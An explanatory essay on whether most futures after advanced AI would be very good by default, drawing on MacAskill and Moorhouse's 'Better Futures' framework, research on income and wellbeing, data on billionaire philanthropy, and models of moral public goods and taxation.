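# Would most ordinary futures after advanced AI be very good by default?

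## What does it mean to say that most futures would be very good?

Advanced AI means, roughly, systems that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Writers on the subject ask whether humanity will survive the arrival of such systems and, if it does, how good the future will be. Some are hopeful that a civilisation that got through the transition would have enormous wealth, time to think, and good reasons to bargain instead of fight, and that these might lead to a very good world even if nobody had planned one. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who write for the research organisation Forethought, are among the most thorough doubters. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from them.

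*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that if surviving civilisations would fall far short of what they could achieve, improving those futures deserves roughly as much priority as preventing extinction. If they would come close to the best achievable future anyway, preventing extinction would secure most of the possible value.

### Which futures count

The claim is about default futures, meaning those humanity would reach if it survived, with no more serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome than exists today. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) weight these futures by likelihood, so "most" means most of the probability, and far-fetched worlds count for little however many there are. The effort they hold at today's level is effort to promote the good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who fights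 poverty, and would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more, has a different motive. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold this effort fixed to measure how large a target a great future is, and ask separately whether people will come to aim at it. Optimists use "by default" more loosely, to include people coming to care more about others because of wealth or argument, without anyone organising it.

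An optimist who says that most *reasonable* futures would be very good is excluding human extinction, permanent tyranny, and takeover by AI systems whose goals are alien to anything people value. This boundary is hard to draw cleanly. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell draw it by value, counting humanity as having survived unless something happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a future worth almost nothing. They concede that, awkwardly, some AI takeovers and some human coups then count as failures to survive, while others count as survival with a poor outcome. Excluding every takeover by AI with alien goals and every permanent tyranny, however valuable the result, keeps the focus on the worlds the optimist has in mind, where many people still have a say.

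These exclusions make the claim conditional, so someone who thinks tyranny is likely can accept it and still be pessimistic about the future. The exclusions also have to be limited. The claim would become true by definition if an optimist also excluded every future that mistreats animals or digital minds (computer-based beings that may be conscious or have interests that count morally).

### Three claims of rising strength

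The weakest version of the claim is that default futures would be better than no future at all, and even this is disputed. *Should we expect the future to be good* (2024), a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, criticises one influential case for optimism and notes that if the future is not likely to be good, preventing astronomical suffering becomes more important relative to preventing extinction. It concludes with deep uncertainty, arguing that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future when so many unknown parameters interact. The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds some ways a surviving civilisation could end up worse than nothing, such as spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or punishing wrongdoers to excess. It attaches no probabilities to these outcomes, so it shows only that they are possible. In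 the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, where he answered readers' questions, Moorhouse explained that the series left negative futures aside to keep its argument focused, and that neither he nor MacAskill thinks them very unlikely in absolute terms.

A stronger claim is that default futures are very good in absolute terms. This depends on whether people and other beings would be happy, free and safe, and on how their world would compare with the present one. The claim has no numerical threshold and may not need one. Most people would consider a world very good if it had no war, poverty or serious disease and nearly everyone in it was glad to be alive.

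The strongest claim compares default futures with the best humanity could achieve. A mostly-great future has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and a near-best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a eutopia, has at least 90%.

A very good future after advanced AI could still be far from near-best, because the best feasible future might be vastly larger, and much stranger, than anything a contented population would think to ask for. The two are easy to confuse because they tend to go together in ordinary life. A very good holiday, for example, is usually not much worse than the best holiday one could have had.

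### Scoring a future with gambles

"Half the value" needs a scale, and goodness has no natural unit, so Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define a scale. They first fix two points on it. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has value 0, and a best feasible future has value 1. A best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed estimate of how they could go. This is less good than the best conceivable future.

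To score some other future F, look for the probability p at which two prospects are equally good. One is F for certain. The other is a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. The value of F is then p:

v(F) = p, when F for certain is exactly as good as the gamble.

If having F for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, F is worth 0.3. If a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having F for certain, F is worth less than 0.5 and is not a mostly-great future.

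The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Economists use the theory for one person's preferences, and Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to what is better overall. It works for any moral view whose ranking of prospects meets four conditions. The view must rank every pair of prospects; if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C; an outcome that lies between two others must be exactly as good as some gamble between them; and mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the first condition a very substantive assumption. On some views two futures can be incomparable, in which case numbers can't represent how they compare.

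Equal steps on the scale count equally, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 gains as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, and 0.5 is not a threshold. Each moral view has its own scale, with the best feasible future according to that view at the top, so the same world can score high on one view and close to zero on another.

A future's score also doesn't imply that anyone should gamble. A person may judge that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is a better prospect than a safe future, and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives. Someone's horror at the gamble may therefore really be horror at whoever would choose it, in which case it is poor evidence about what the safe future is worth.

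### Very good and still far from the best

Much of this debate relies on one imagined world, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of groups and cultures to belong to. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

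Some people would be content with a common-sense utopia. Their view, "easygoing liberalism", is that what matters is for people to live the lives they want, whatever those turn out to be, so material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. Nearly anyone could agree that a common-sense utopia would be wonderful, but easygoing liberalism also implies that it would contain most of what is worth having.

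Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much that last step matters with an example about moral uncertainty. They score the same futures on three utilitarian views that differ over whether value has limits, using numbers chosen for illustration.

| Future | Value has no limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
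| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The people in common-sense utopia are equally happy and free in every column, whether the score is 0.0001 or 0.8. A future can therefore be very good in absolute terms without being mostly great. The low score comes from a linear view, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value, without limit. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, if an ideal society filled the Milky Way and the other galaxies went to no very good use, the future would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia fits inside one solar system, so 0.0001 is, if anything, too high.

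On the linear view, common-sense utopia scores so low that a 1-in-5,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On the views that score common-sense utopia at 0.8, the gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 80%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this implication of the linear view seems bizarre. They conclude that most futures fall far short of the best feasible one, though they don't think this is obvious.

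We can't tell from near-zero scores like these whether default futures would be wonderful to live in. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren, but in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautioned that its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

The last row of the table shows how most futures could be very good while the future is still bad in expectation. Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 default futures were common-sense utopias and the remaining one was the worst feasible future. Using the values in the right-hand column, the average value of these futures would be about −0.2, which is worse than extinction.

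### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures comes close in value to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if only a narrow range does. The difference is one of degree, but they suggest counting a view as fussy if the probability that a default future is mostly-great on that view is very small, say under 1%. A view can be easygoing because flaws reduce a future's value only a little, or because value levels off with scale, so that a small share of the available resources is enough to secure most of what matters.

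Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are fussy, not just linear utilitarian ones. On many conservative and religious views, for example, a rich and free society could keep eroding traditional or spiritually enlightened ways of life, and reaching a great future would take a lot of steering. A utilitarian with a linear view can agree that common-sense utopia is very good and regret only that much more was possible, whereas a devout critic may deny that it is very good. So even the claim that a future is very good in absolute terms depends on some moral view, though probably a much more widely shared one than the claim that it is near the best.

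Great futures could still be likely even if a fussy view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to an expedition sailing for an uninhabited island. The expedition may succeed because the island is large and close, as it would be if an easygoing view were correct. It may succeed because the ship has good navigation and the crew steers for the island, as would happen if most people came to see what is best and wanted to bring it about. Or it may send out many small boats, only some of which need to arrive, just as a minority with the right aims might get what it wants through trade with everyone else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, uses the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

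In the same discussion thread, a reader pointed out to Moorhouse that the image misleadingly suggests a voyage either reaches the island or fails. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already moving through better and worse regions of the sea, which might settle in very good waters without ever sighting land. Moorhouse agreed that the analogy can be confusing. The reader's version better fits the claim that default futures would be very good in absolute terms.

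### Two pictures of how it might happen

Long before this vocabulary existed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why anyone should expect the future to be good. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) distinguishes two stories that people often conflate. In the first, the decision-makers have morally valuable lives and want the best for themselves, and bargaining with each other produces a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people in the future are altruists who use their influence to make the world rich and valuable.

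The stories imply different priorities for work today. Someone who expects self-interest and bargaining to make the future good will want effective governments, efficient markets, and people who know what makes them happy. Someone who relies on altruists instead will care more about what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them have.

Forethought observes that hardly anyone in history set out to make the whole world rich, yet it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people who pursue their own gain often do best by cooperating. This supports expecting good lives by default, but it is weaker support for expecting near-best futures. People who want good things for themselves have little reason to create new happy people, or to make sure that new kinds of mind enjoy their existence. For this reason Christiano, who values a world with twice as many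 happy people about twice as much, thinks most of a world's goodness comes from altruists' deliberate efforts to make it good.

Some of the arguments behind these pictures are that abundance will give most people very good lives, that the very rich will spend more on others, and that moral progress will continue. The others are that reflection will lead people to agree and to act on their conclusions, that bargaining will give each group most of what it wants, and that people who care about the long run will gain influence. Factory farming counts against these arguments, as does the prospect of something similar for digital minds. The fussy views also count against them if those views express a standard that many people share.

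## Would material abundance give most people very good lives?

The simplest case for optimism is that advanced AI could produce enough to give nearly everyone what they want for themselves. If machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, an economy can grow without more workers. Forethought expects whoever decides how society goes to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. People's needs for food, housing, medicine and leisure would grow far more slowly, so a tiny part of the output could meet them. People who get what they want mostly have good lives, and a world full of such lives is very good.

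The argument makes two jumps, from total output to each person's life, and from each person's life to the value of the whole.

### How far a small share would go

Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their consumption, u = ln(c). Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of welfare, ln 2 or about 0.69, whether the person starts on $1,000 a year or $1 million. An extra $1,000 a year therefore adds about 0.69 for someone living on $1,000 but only ln(1.01), or about 0.01, for someone living on $100,000, which is about one-seventieth as much.

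Suppose that a world economy producing $20,000 per person grows a thousandfold, to $20 million per person, and that a few owners receive all of it. A 1% tax, shared out equally, would pay everyone $200,000 a year. On a logarithmic scale, someone who used to live on $1,000 a year gains ln(200), or about 5.3, equivalent to more than seven doublings of income. Each owner loses about 0.01, the same as anyone would lose from a 1% pay cut today.

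### What happens to wellbeing as incomes rise

Comparisons between countries fit the logarithmic assumption well. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) used Gallup surveys from 155 countries that asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Each doubling of income per head went with average wellbeing about 0.23 standard deviations higher (0.33 for each unit of log income), where a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers within one country. Stevenson and Wolfers found no income level at which the gains stop, though many researchers had claimed that they stop once a country can meet basic needs. The slope was steeper above $15,000 per head than below it.

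Richer individuals are happier on average, but only slightly. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, which came from 33,391 employed American adults who reported on their phones several times a day how they felt. They concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that average happiness rises steadily with log income, but that among the least happy 15–20% it levels off at about $100,000. They suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may be among the miseries that more money does not relieve. The correlation between happiness and log income was only 0.09, and median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000.

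Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalysed the same data without assuming a threshold and found that a bent line did not clearly fit better than a straight one. He also noted that the data are sparse above $200,000. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, tried to fill this gap by comparing 33,269 Americans of mixed incomes with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, from earlier studies. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 among people on low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthy. This comparison doesn't show that money caused the difference, since cheerful people may also earn more.

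Other researchers doubt that growth makes a whole society happier. The economist Richard Easterlin noticed in 1974 that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but that happiness does not seem to rise in step with income over the long run. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) found that faster growth did not go with a significantly greater rise in happiness, either in 54 countries over an average of 28 years or in 96 countries over about 14 years. Their main explanation is social comparison, meaning that a raise makes people happier if their neighbours don't get one too.

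Easterlin and O'Connor left out formerly communist countries whose happiness data begin only after their economies had collapsed, arguing that these data show a recovery rather than a long-term trend. When those countries are included, the relationship between economic growth and happiness becomes statistically significant. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends the exclusion and adds that the paradox also holds in poor countries. Nigeria's output per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

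A newer reply is that the surveys miss progress because people change how they use the scale. Someone who answers 7 in two years may be equally satisfied in both, or may be more satisfied in the later year but have a higher standard for a 7. In slides from 2024, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik propose comparing what people said about their lives at the time with how they later rate that period. They apply this correction to American archives in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026) and find that wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, on a par with GDP. The method depends on memory, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it felt.

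These estimates give very different forecasts for a society a thousand times richer, which is about ten doublings. If the individual American figures held at those incomes, people would be about 12 points happier on the 100-point scale. Easterlin and O'Connor calculate that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point on a ten-point scale in their longer series, and 500 years in their shorter one. At those rates, a thousandfold rise in income would add about 0.7 or 1.4 points on that scale. Their largest estimate across all their samples is 100 years per point. An extra 1% a year for a century multiplies income only 2.7 times, so at that rate a thousandfold rise would add almost seven points.

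No survey has sampled anyone in such a society, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. They could be too low, because money today can't buy a reliable cure for depression or an extra century of health, and a far more advanced economy might sell both. They could also be too high, because automation might take away people's jobs. Everyone in Killingsworth's main sample was employed, and Easterlin concluded that full employment does raise a nation's happiness.

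The evidence suggests that abundance would probably make lives better, especially for the poor, though perhaps by less than you would expect from the size of the economy. Satisfaction surveys also leave out some of what makes a life good. A society where people live much longer and fewer children die has gained a great deal, even if people report the same satisfaction as before.

### Who would own the output

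Most people could have nothing even if the average were $20 million per person. Households get income from work, property, and transfers from governments or other people, and most adults today depend mainly on work. Once a machine can do a job for less than it costs to keep a worker alive, wages for that job can't support anyone, however productive the economy is. Wages might stay high enough to live on in tasks that still needed a human, such as some kinds of care, worship or sport, and could even rise as everything else became cheap. It is hard to know how many people such work could support.

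Owning assets would protect some people very well. If the economy grew a thousandfold and every asset grew with it, a family with $5,000 in shares would end up with $5 million, but a family with no shares would still have none. Assets might also grow unevenly. Most of the gains could go to the owners of AI companies, chips, energy and land, and a pension fund invested in other things might miss them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a tiny number of people could also end up controlling nearly all the resources of other star systems if the first to arrive may claim them.

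That leaves transfers. The 1% tax in the example above needs a government able and willing to collect it, and people in countries without much AI capital would need foreign governments to share the proceeds. Owners might give some of their wealth away, but they might also use it to gain political power and block the tax.

Material abundance would make ending poverty very cheap, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would pay for it. A weak sense of duty or a little pressure from voters may be enough when the bill is 1%, but the world already leaves many cheap things undone. For example, millions of children die every year from diseases that are easy to prevent. Optimists must therefore also assume something about institutions, for instance that enough of today's welfare states and voting rights will survive as most people stop being economically necessary.

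If that premise holds, people could have very good lives despite great inequality. Suppose that 1% of people take 99% of the output and everyone shares the rest equally. Most people would get about $200,000 a year, as before, while each member of the richest 1% would get almost $2 billion. On the logarithmic assumption, the majority would be doing well, though they may not feel that they are if they judge their lives mainly by comparison with others.

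### Goods that abundance can't supply to everyone

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, are valuable partly because other people have less of them. Examples are a place at the most prestigious university, fame, and the largest house on the street. Making everyone a hundred times richer does not let more people rank first. With vast wealth, people may only compete over different things, and Forethought imagines people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have.

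Scarcity of this kind is easy to confuse with ordinary scarcity, which more production can relieve. Earth's coastline is limited, but a rich civilisation could build more beaches, and many people would be just as happy with them. It could not put everyone in the top 1%. It might still ease the competition by giving people more ways to excel, since someone with an undistinguished career can be the best chess player in the village. A great variety of communities would also give people more choice about whom they compared themselves with.

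Positional goods matter more if wellbeing depends heavily on how people compare with others. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, tested whether it does, using data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. They reasoned that if only relative income mattered, people in richer counties would on average feel no better than people in poorer ones. They found that absolute and relative income both reduced negative emotion, but only relative income improved positive emotion. If this held generally, abundance would reduce misery more than it increased joy. A world with very little misery would still be a great improvement on this one, and status would be no scarcer than it is today. Positional goods therefore limit the benefits of abundance but don't cancel them, unless people spend so much of their new wealth competing for status that they neglect what would have made them happy.

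### From each person's good to the overall good

If everyone does get what they want, whether the outcome is very good, or even near-best, depends on how closely self-interest tracks value. Forethought's analogy with wealth, which has grown though almost nobody aimed to increase the total, offers some hope that good lives might spread in the same way.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because everyone knows what money is for, while people may be wrong about what is ultimately good for them. Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists say it consists of good experiences, others say it consists of getting what one wants, and a third group adds objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these theories have similar practical implications today, because health, money and education help on all of them. The implications would differ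 in a civilisation that could redesign its members. A being in constant bliss, with no friends and nothing left to learn, has an ideal life according to hedonism but a nearly empty one on the third account. If hedonism is true, people who refuse to become such beings are making an enormous mistake, though Forethought accepts that refusing may be reasonable.

This point counts more against the claim that most people would have the best possible lives than against the claim that they would have very good ones. Someone who turns down perfect bliss for a long, free and happy life of the familiar kind may be far from the best possible life, but is not badly off. To show that such a life is not even very good, a critic would have to argue that people are mistaken about ordinary happiness as well as about bliss.

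Even if everyone understood their own good perfectly, self-interest would give them little reason to create additional happy people. The absence of those people matters most on the total view in population ethics, which values a population by the sum of its members' wellbeing. The people who do exist would be no worse off, so the objection mainly affects the claim that the future would be near-best.

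Some things may also be valuable without being good for anyone in particular. If wild nature or beauty has value in itself, people who protect it only for their own enjoyment will protect too little. Some egalitarians hold that benefiting people who are already well off can make the world worse by increasing inequality. However, people with quite different aims will still want knowledge and great feats of engineering as means to those aims. Forethought accepts that if such things are valuable in themselves, this shared demand for them may be a reason to expect a future that is very good in absolute terms. But people who want something only as a means tend to stop at what is useful. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than a collector.

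Suppose that all value lies in the wellbeing of individuals and that goodness is a property of conscious experiences. Suppose also that having a good experience puts a person in direct contact with this property, which makes them more likely to believe that the experience is good. People exploring what they enjoy would then gradually discover what is valuable, much as people learn which foods are sweet by tasting them. Everyone pursuing their own interest could end up seeking the same excellent experiences that a perfectly informed altruist would have chosen for them.

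Forethought thinks these assumptions have some merit but that nobody should be confident in them. They also require people to try the experiences, and someone repelled by the idea of a radically different mind may never do so. People might even be unable to have the best experiences while remaining themselves, just as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. They could then create those experiences only for someone else, and self-interest would give them no reason to.

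## Would people who became very rich spend more on others?

Most people also care at least a little about others, and a second argument from abundance is that this would be enough to make them spend much more on others if they became very rich. Spending more on yourself brings less and less benefit, but the desire to help others is harder to satisfy, because the thousandth child cured of malaria gains as much as the first. As people get richer, they would eventually rather give another dollar away than keep it. Forethought notes that, with enough wealth, even a weak preference for promoting the good would then lead people to spend almost everything on it.

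### A model of giving

Suppose someone has wealth W, spends c on themselves and gives away g, so that W = c + g. Their satisfaction is

u = ln(c) + a·g,

where a is how much they care about each dollar given. The last dollar they spend on themselves adds 1/c, while a dollar given always adds a. They therefore keep their money as long as 1/c is larger than a, and give away everything beyond c = 1/a.

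If a is one millionth, people spend at most $1 million on themselves and give away the rest. A person with $100,000 gives nothing, one with $10 million gives 90%, and one with $1 billion gives 99.9%. If they cared half as much about others, they would spend up to $2 million on themselves, and the billionaire would still give 99.8%. At very high levels of wealth, the share people give depends little on how altruistic they are, provided they are altruistic at all.

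This result depends on giving never having diminishing returns. That is realistic for a single donor today, whose gifts are tiny compared with the need. It is less realistic for a whole society of rich donors, because the people they help would also become richer, and each further dollar would help them less. Altruists who care only about people who already exist would eventually run out of useful things to buy, while those who also want to create more happy lives would not. The more limited altruism could be enough for a future that is very good in absolute terms, but a near-best future on a linear view needs people who want to keep creating happy lives.

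### Selfish wants that never run out

Self-interested wants can be linear too. Forethought points out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies. Let s be the amount a person spends on such things and b the value they get from each dollar of it:

u = ln(c) + b·s + a·g, with W = c + s + g.

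If b is greater than a, a dollar spent on copies or galaxies always beats a dollar given away, so people give nothing, however rich they are. Suppose that a is still one millionth and b is two millionths. The billionaire who gave away 99.9% now spends $500,000 on ordinary consumption and the other $999.5 million on copies of themselves. If they were a thousand times richer, they would spend all the extra money on more copies. If b were slightly below a instead, the billionaire would again give away 99.9%.

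Real people are rarely so all-or-nothing, but the general point still holds. Extremely rich people would spend nearly all their money on whichever desire fades most slowly, and the argument from abundance doesn't show that this desire will be altruistic. Today's rich can't buy distant galaxies or copies of themselves, so their selfish desires may run out sooner than those of people with better technology.

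### What rich people give now

People on ordinary incomes give some of their money away and most billionaires keep most of theirs, although the simple model implies that the first group gives nothing and the second gives nearly everything. Individuals in the United States gave $394 billion in 2025, or between 1% and 2% of their income, according to *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard,' Americans gave a record* (Fore, 2026). The 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.4% of their wealth, according to *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (Forbes, 2026). Among these 400 people, 177 have given less than 1%, and 45 of those have given nothing or close to it. Only 13 have given 20% or more, including George Soros (74%) and Warren Buffett (33.5%).

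Their giving has also not kept up with their wealth. The 400 fortunes grew by 21% in a year, while the share given away fell from 5% in 2024 to 4.6% in 2025 and 4.4% in 2026. ThinkAdvisor (2024) reported that a third of the list had given away less than 1%, and that proportion is now more than 40%. But a few years of rapidly rising share prices are weak evidence about the long run, since donors may need time to catch up.

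Forethought estimates that billionaires worldwide give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% real return. It puts their wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at that rate, and their annual giving at about $50 billion. Newer figures give a similar result. Fakti's *For the First Time Ever, the Number of Billionaires Has Surpassed 3,300* (2026) reports a count by the bank UBS of 3,302 billionaires with a combined $19.7 trillion, which would earn about $985 billion a year at the same rate. Altrata (2024), a firm that collects data on wealthy people, attributed 8% of all giving by individuals in 2022 to billionaires. Individuals gave $650 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Spear's' *UHNW philanthropy hits $250 billion, as ultra-wealthy fill public funding gaps* (2026). If the billionaires' share was still 8%, they gave $52 billion, or about 5%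 of what their wealth would earn.

This estimate may be too low, because the lifetime giving of the Forbes 400 alone rose by $47 billion in a year, though some of that may reflect changes in who was on the list. Even if the estimate were doubled, billionaires would be giving only about a tenth of their notional income. But a 5% return understates how much richer they have become. Their combined wealth grew by about $3.9 trillion in the latest year, partly because more people became billionaires, and the estimated $52 billion in giving is only 1.3% of that. So whether the very rich give a larger share of their income than ordinary Americans depends on what counts as income.

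The share people give doesn't clearly rise among the rich either. People with more than $30 million gave $250 billion in 2025, and NonProfit PRO's *Ultra High Net Worth Donors Hit Record High, Expanding Major-Gift Prospects* (2026) puts their wealth at $63.8 trillion. If they earned a 5% return, they gave about 8% of their income, slightly more than the estimate for billionaires. Across the population, Forethought sees very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and thinks it might even be negative within rich countries.

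Differences in giving between countries seem to depend on custom as well as wealth. More than a third of the world's billionaires live in the Asia-Pacific region, but Asia's ultra-wealthy gave only $34.4 billion of the $250 billion. Altrata attributes North America's large share partly to its long tradition of giving. The governments of rich countries spend a smaller share of national income on foreign aid than they did in 1960, although their countries are far richer now.

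Giving varies as much among people whose fortunes are tied to AI as among other billionaires. Google's co-founder Larry Page has given less than 1% of his wealth. Elon Musk has given 0.06% of his, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan have given $6.1 billion, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos y cuánto dinero donaron* (2026), including more than $400 million in 2025 for biology research that uses AI. The co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, they will fit the optimists' model far better than most billionaires, but pledges are weak evidence. Musk has given so little despite signing the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's fortune, in 2012.

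### Are today's billionaires a fair test?

Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so its figures leave out what people will give later. Buffett has promised more than 99% of his fortune, and some donors let their money grow before giving it away. Others give when they die. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that American bequests came to $62 billion in 2025, a tenth of all giving, including $3.1 billion paid out by the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen seven years after his death.

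An optimist can also argue that today's billionaires aren't rich enough. If a is one trillionth, a person's own consumption stops growing at $1 trillion, so the model implies that a billionaire would give nothing. People a billion times richer than anyone today would be far past that point. The data are consistent with this argument but don't support it.

A different model fits present behaviour better. Suppose that people get diminishing returns from giving as well as from consumption:

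u = (1 − k)·ln(c) + k·ln(g).

People might give the same fraction of their wealth however rich they become. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls this a reasonable description of how people behave now, because donors who learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar rarely give more. If people always give 5%, a society a million times richer gives a million times as much. That could easily end poverty if donors chose to spend it that way. But if value scales linearly with resources, most of the possible value is still unrealised unless the other 95% also happens to go to something valuable.

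### Voting for a levy

The amount people give to charity may be a poor guide to how much they care about others. Someone who would give little alone might vote for a tax that makes everyone contribute. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) argues that even people who care very little about the poor can want heavy redistribution. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as a world without extreme poverty. Each person gets what they want no matter who pays for it, so each is tempted to let others pay.

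Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles, who each earn $10 million a year, and a million peasants, who each earn $1,000. A noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so one peasant's welfare counts a millionth as much as his own. If welfare is logarithmic in income, a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. Giving a peasant a dollar is therefore worth only as much to a noble as spending one cent on himself, so he keeps his money.

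If a law instead takes a dollar from every noble, each still loses only a dollar, but the peasants get $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble. All thousand nobles would vote for this law, and for higher rates until the nobles' total income was no more than the peasants'. With these numbers, the best tax rate for the nobles is 45%, if the tax doesn't shrink the economy. Each noble keeps $5.5 million, and each peasant's income rises to $5,500. Every noble would still prefer to be exempt, so the tax has to apply to all of them.

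A levy could also get people to give even if their selfish wants never run out. If n people pay into a cause they all value, each dollar from one person comes with n − 1 dollars from the others. That dollar is then worth n·a to the person instead of a, so they prefer the levy to spending on themselves whenever n·a is greater than b. The billionaire who valued copies of themselves twice as much as giving would need only two others to join.

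Forethought works through a larger case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone has some basic needs, which they satisfy quickly, and wants as many copies of themselves as possible. They also value some shared good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people, but five billion times less than they value the copies.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
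|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each deciding alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

People's values are the same in every row, so the difference depends entirely on how many people share the wealth and whether they can coordinate. With fewer than five billion contributors, the shared good would get nothing. Forethought thinks people might more plausibly value their own projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, in which case far fewer contributors would be enough. A handful of AI owners holding nearly everything might still be too few.

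### Could people agree on a levy, and would they?

Forethought at first expected advanced AI to let people fund such goods by contract, without a government to force them, but now doubts it. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails when one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. People who could edit their own minds might even make themselves stop caring about the good before anyone asked them to pay. Forethought therefore favours keeping governments that can tax.

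A more speculative idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, might lead people to fund widely valued goods even without governments or widely shared wealth. If the universe is vast enough, it may contain huge numbers of beings who make decisions in similar ways. Someone who chooses to fund a widely valued good then has evidence that many of these beings will do the same, and on some theories of rational choice this is a reason to do it. Free-riding would then make no sense, because a person who kept their money would have evidence that the others were keeping theirs. Even a dictator could have this reason to be generous, but only if they accepted a disputed decision theory and thought their choices were correlated with those of distant strangers.

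Moral public goods help less if people give a fixed fraction of what they have. A levy makes each person's contribution achieve more, but these people wouldn't want to contribute more because of it. This is the model that best describes donors today, and in it coordination doesn't change how much people want to spend on others.

Foreign aid is an imperfect test of the argument. If voters in rich countries regarded ending extreme poverty as a moral public good, you would expect their governments to make binding agreements to pay for it. Those governments have a target of 0.7% of national income, but nobody enforces it and most of them miss it. The United States was spending $60 billion a year on international aid before its current administration took office, and has since cut this by almost 40%, according to Chatham House figures cited by Spear's. A defender of the argument can reply that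 international agreements are usually weak, even on climate change, where voters have much more to gain for themselves. Within countries, taxes pay for much help that charity never matched. This suggests that a levy could work where a single government can collect it, but gives less reason to expect a global one.

### Wants that are neither selfish nor kind

Some of the wants that are hardest to satisfy may be ideological. A believer may want every inhabited world to follow their religion, and a lover of wilderness may want to keep whole galaxies untouched. Such people may unselfishly give up everything for their cause without trying to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. In the model, an ideological cause can take the place of galaxies or copies. If its weight is greater than a, all money beyond ordinary consumption goes to the cause.

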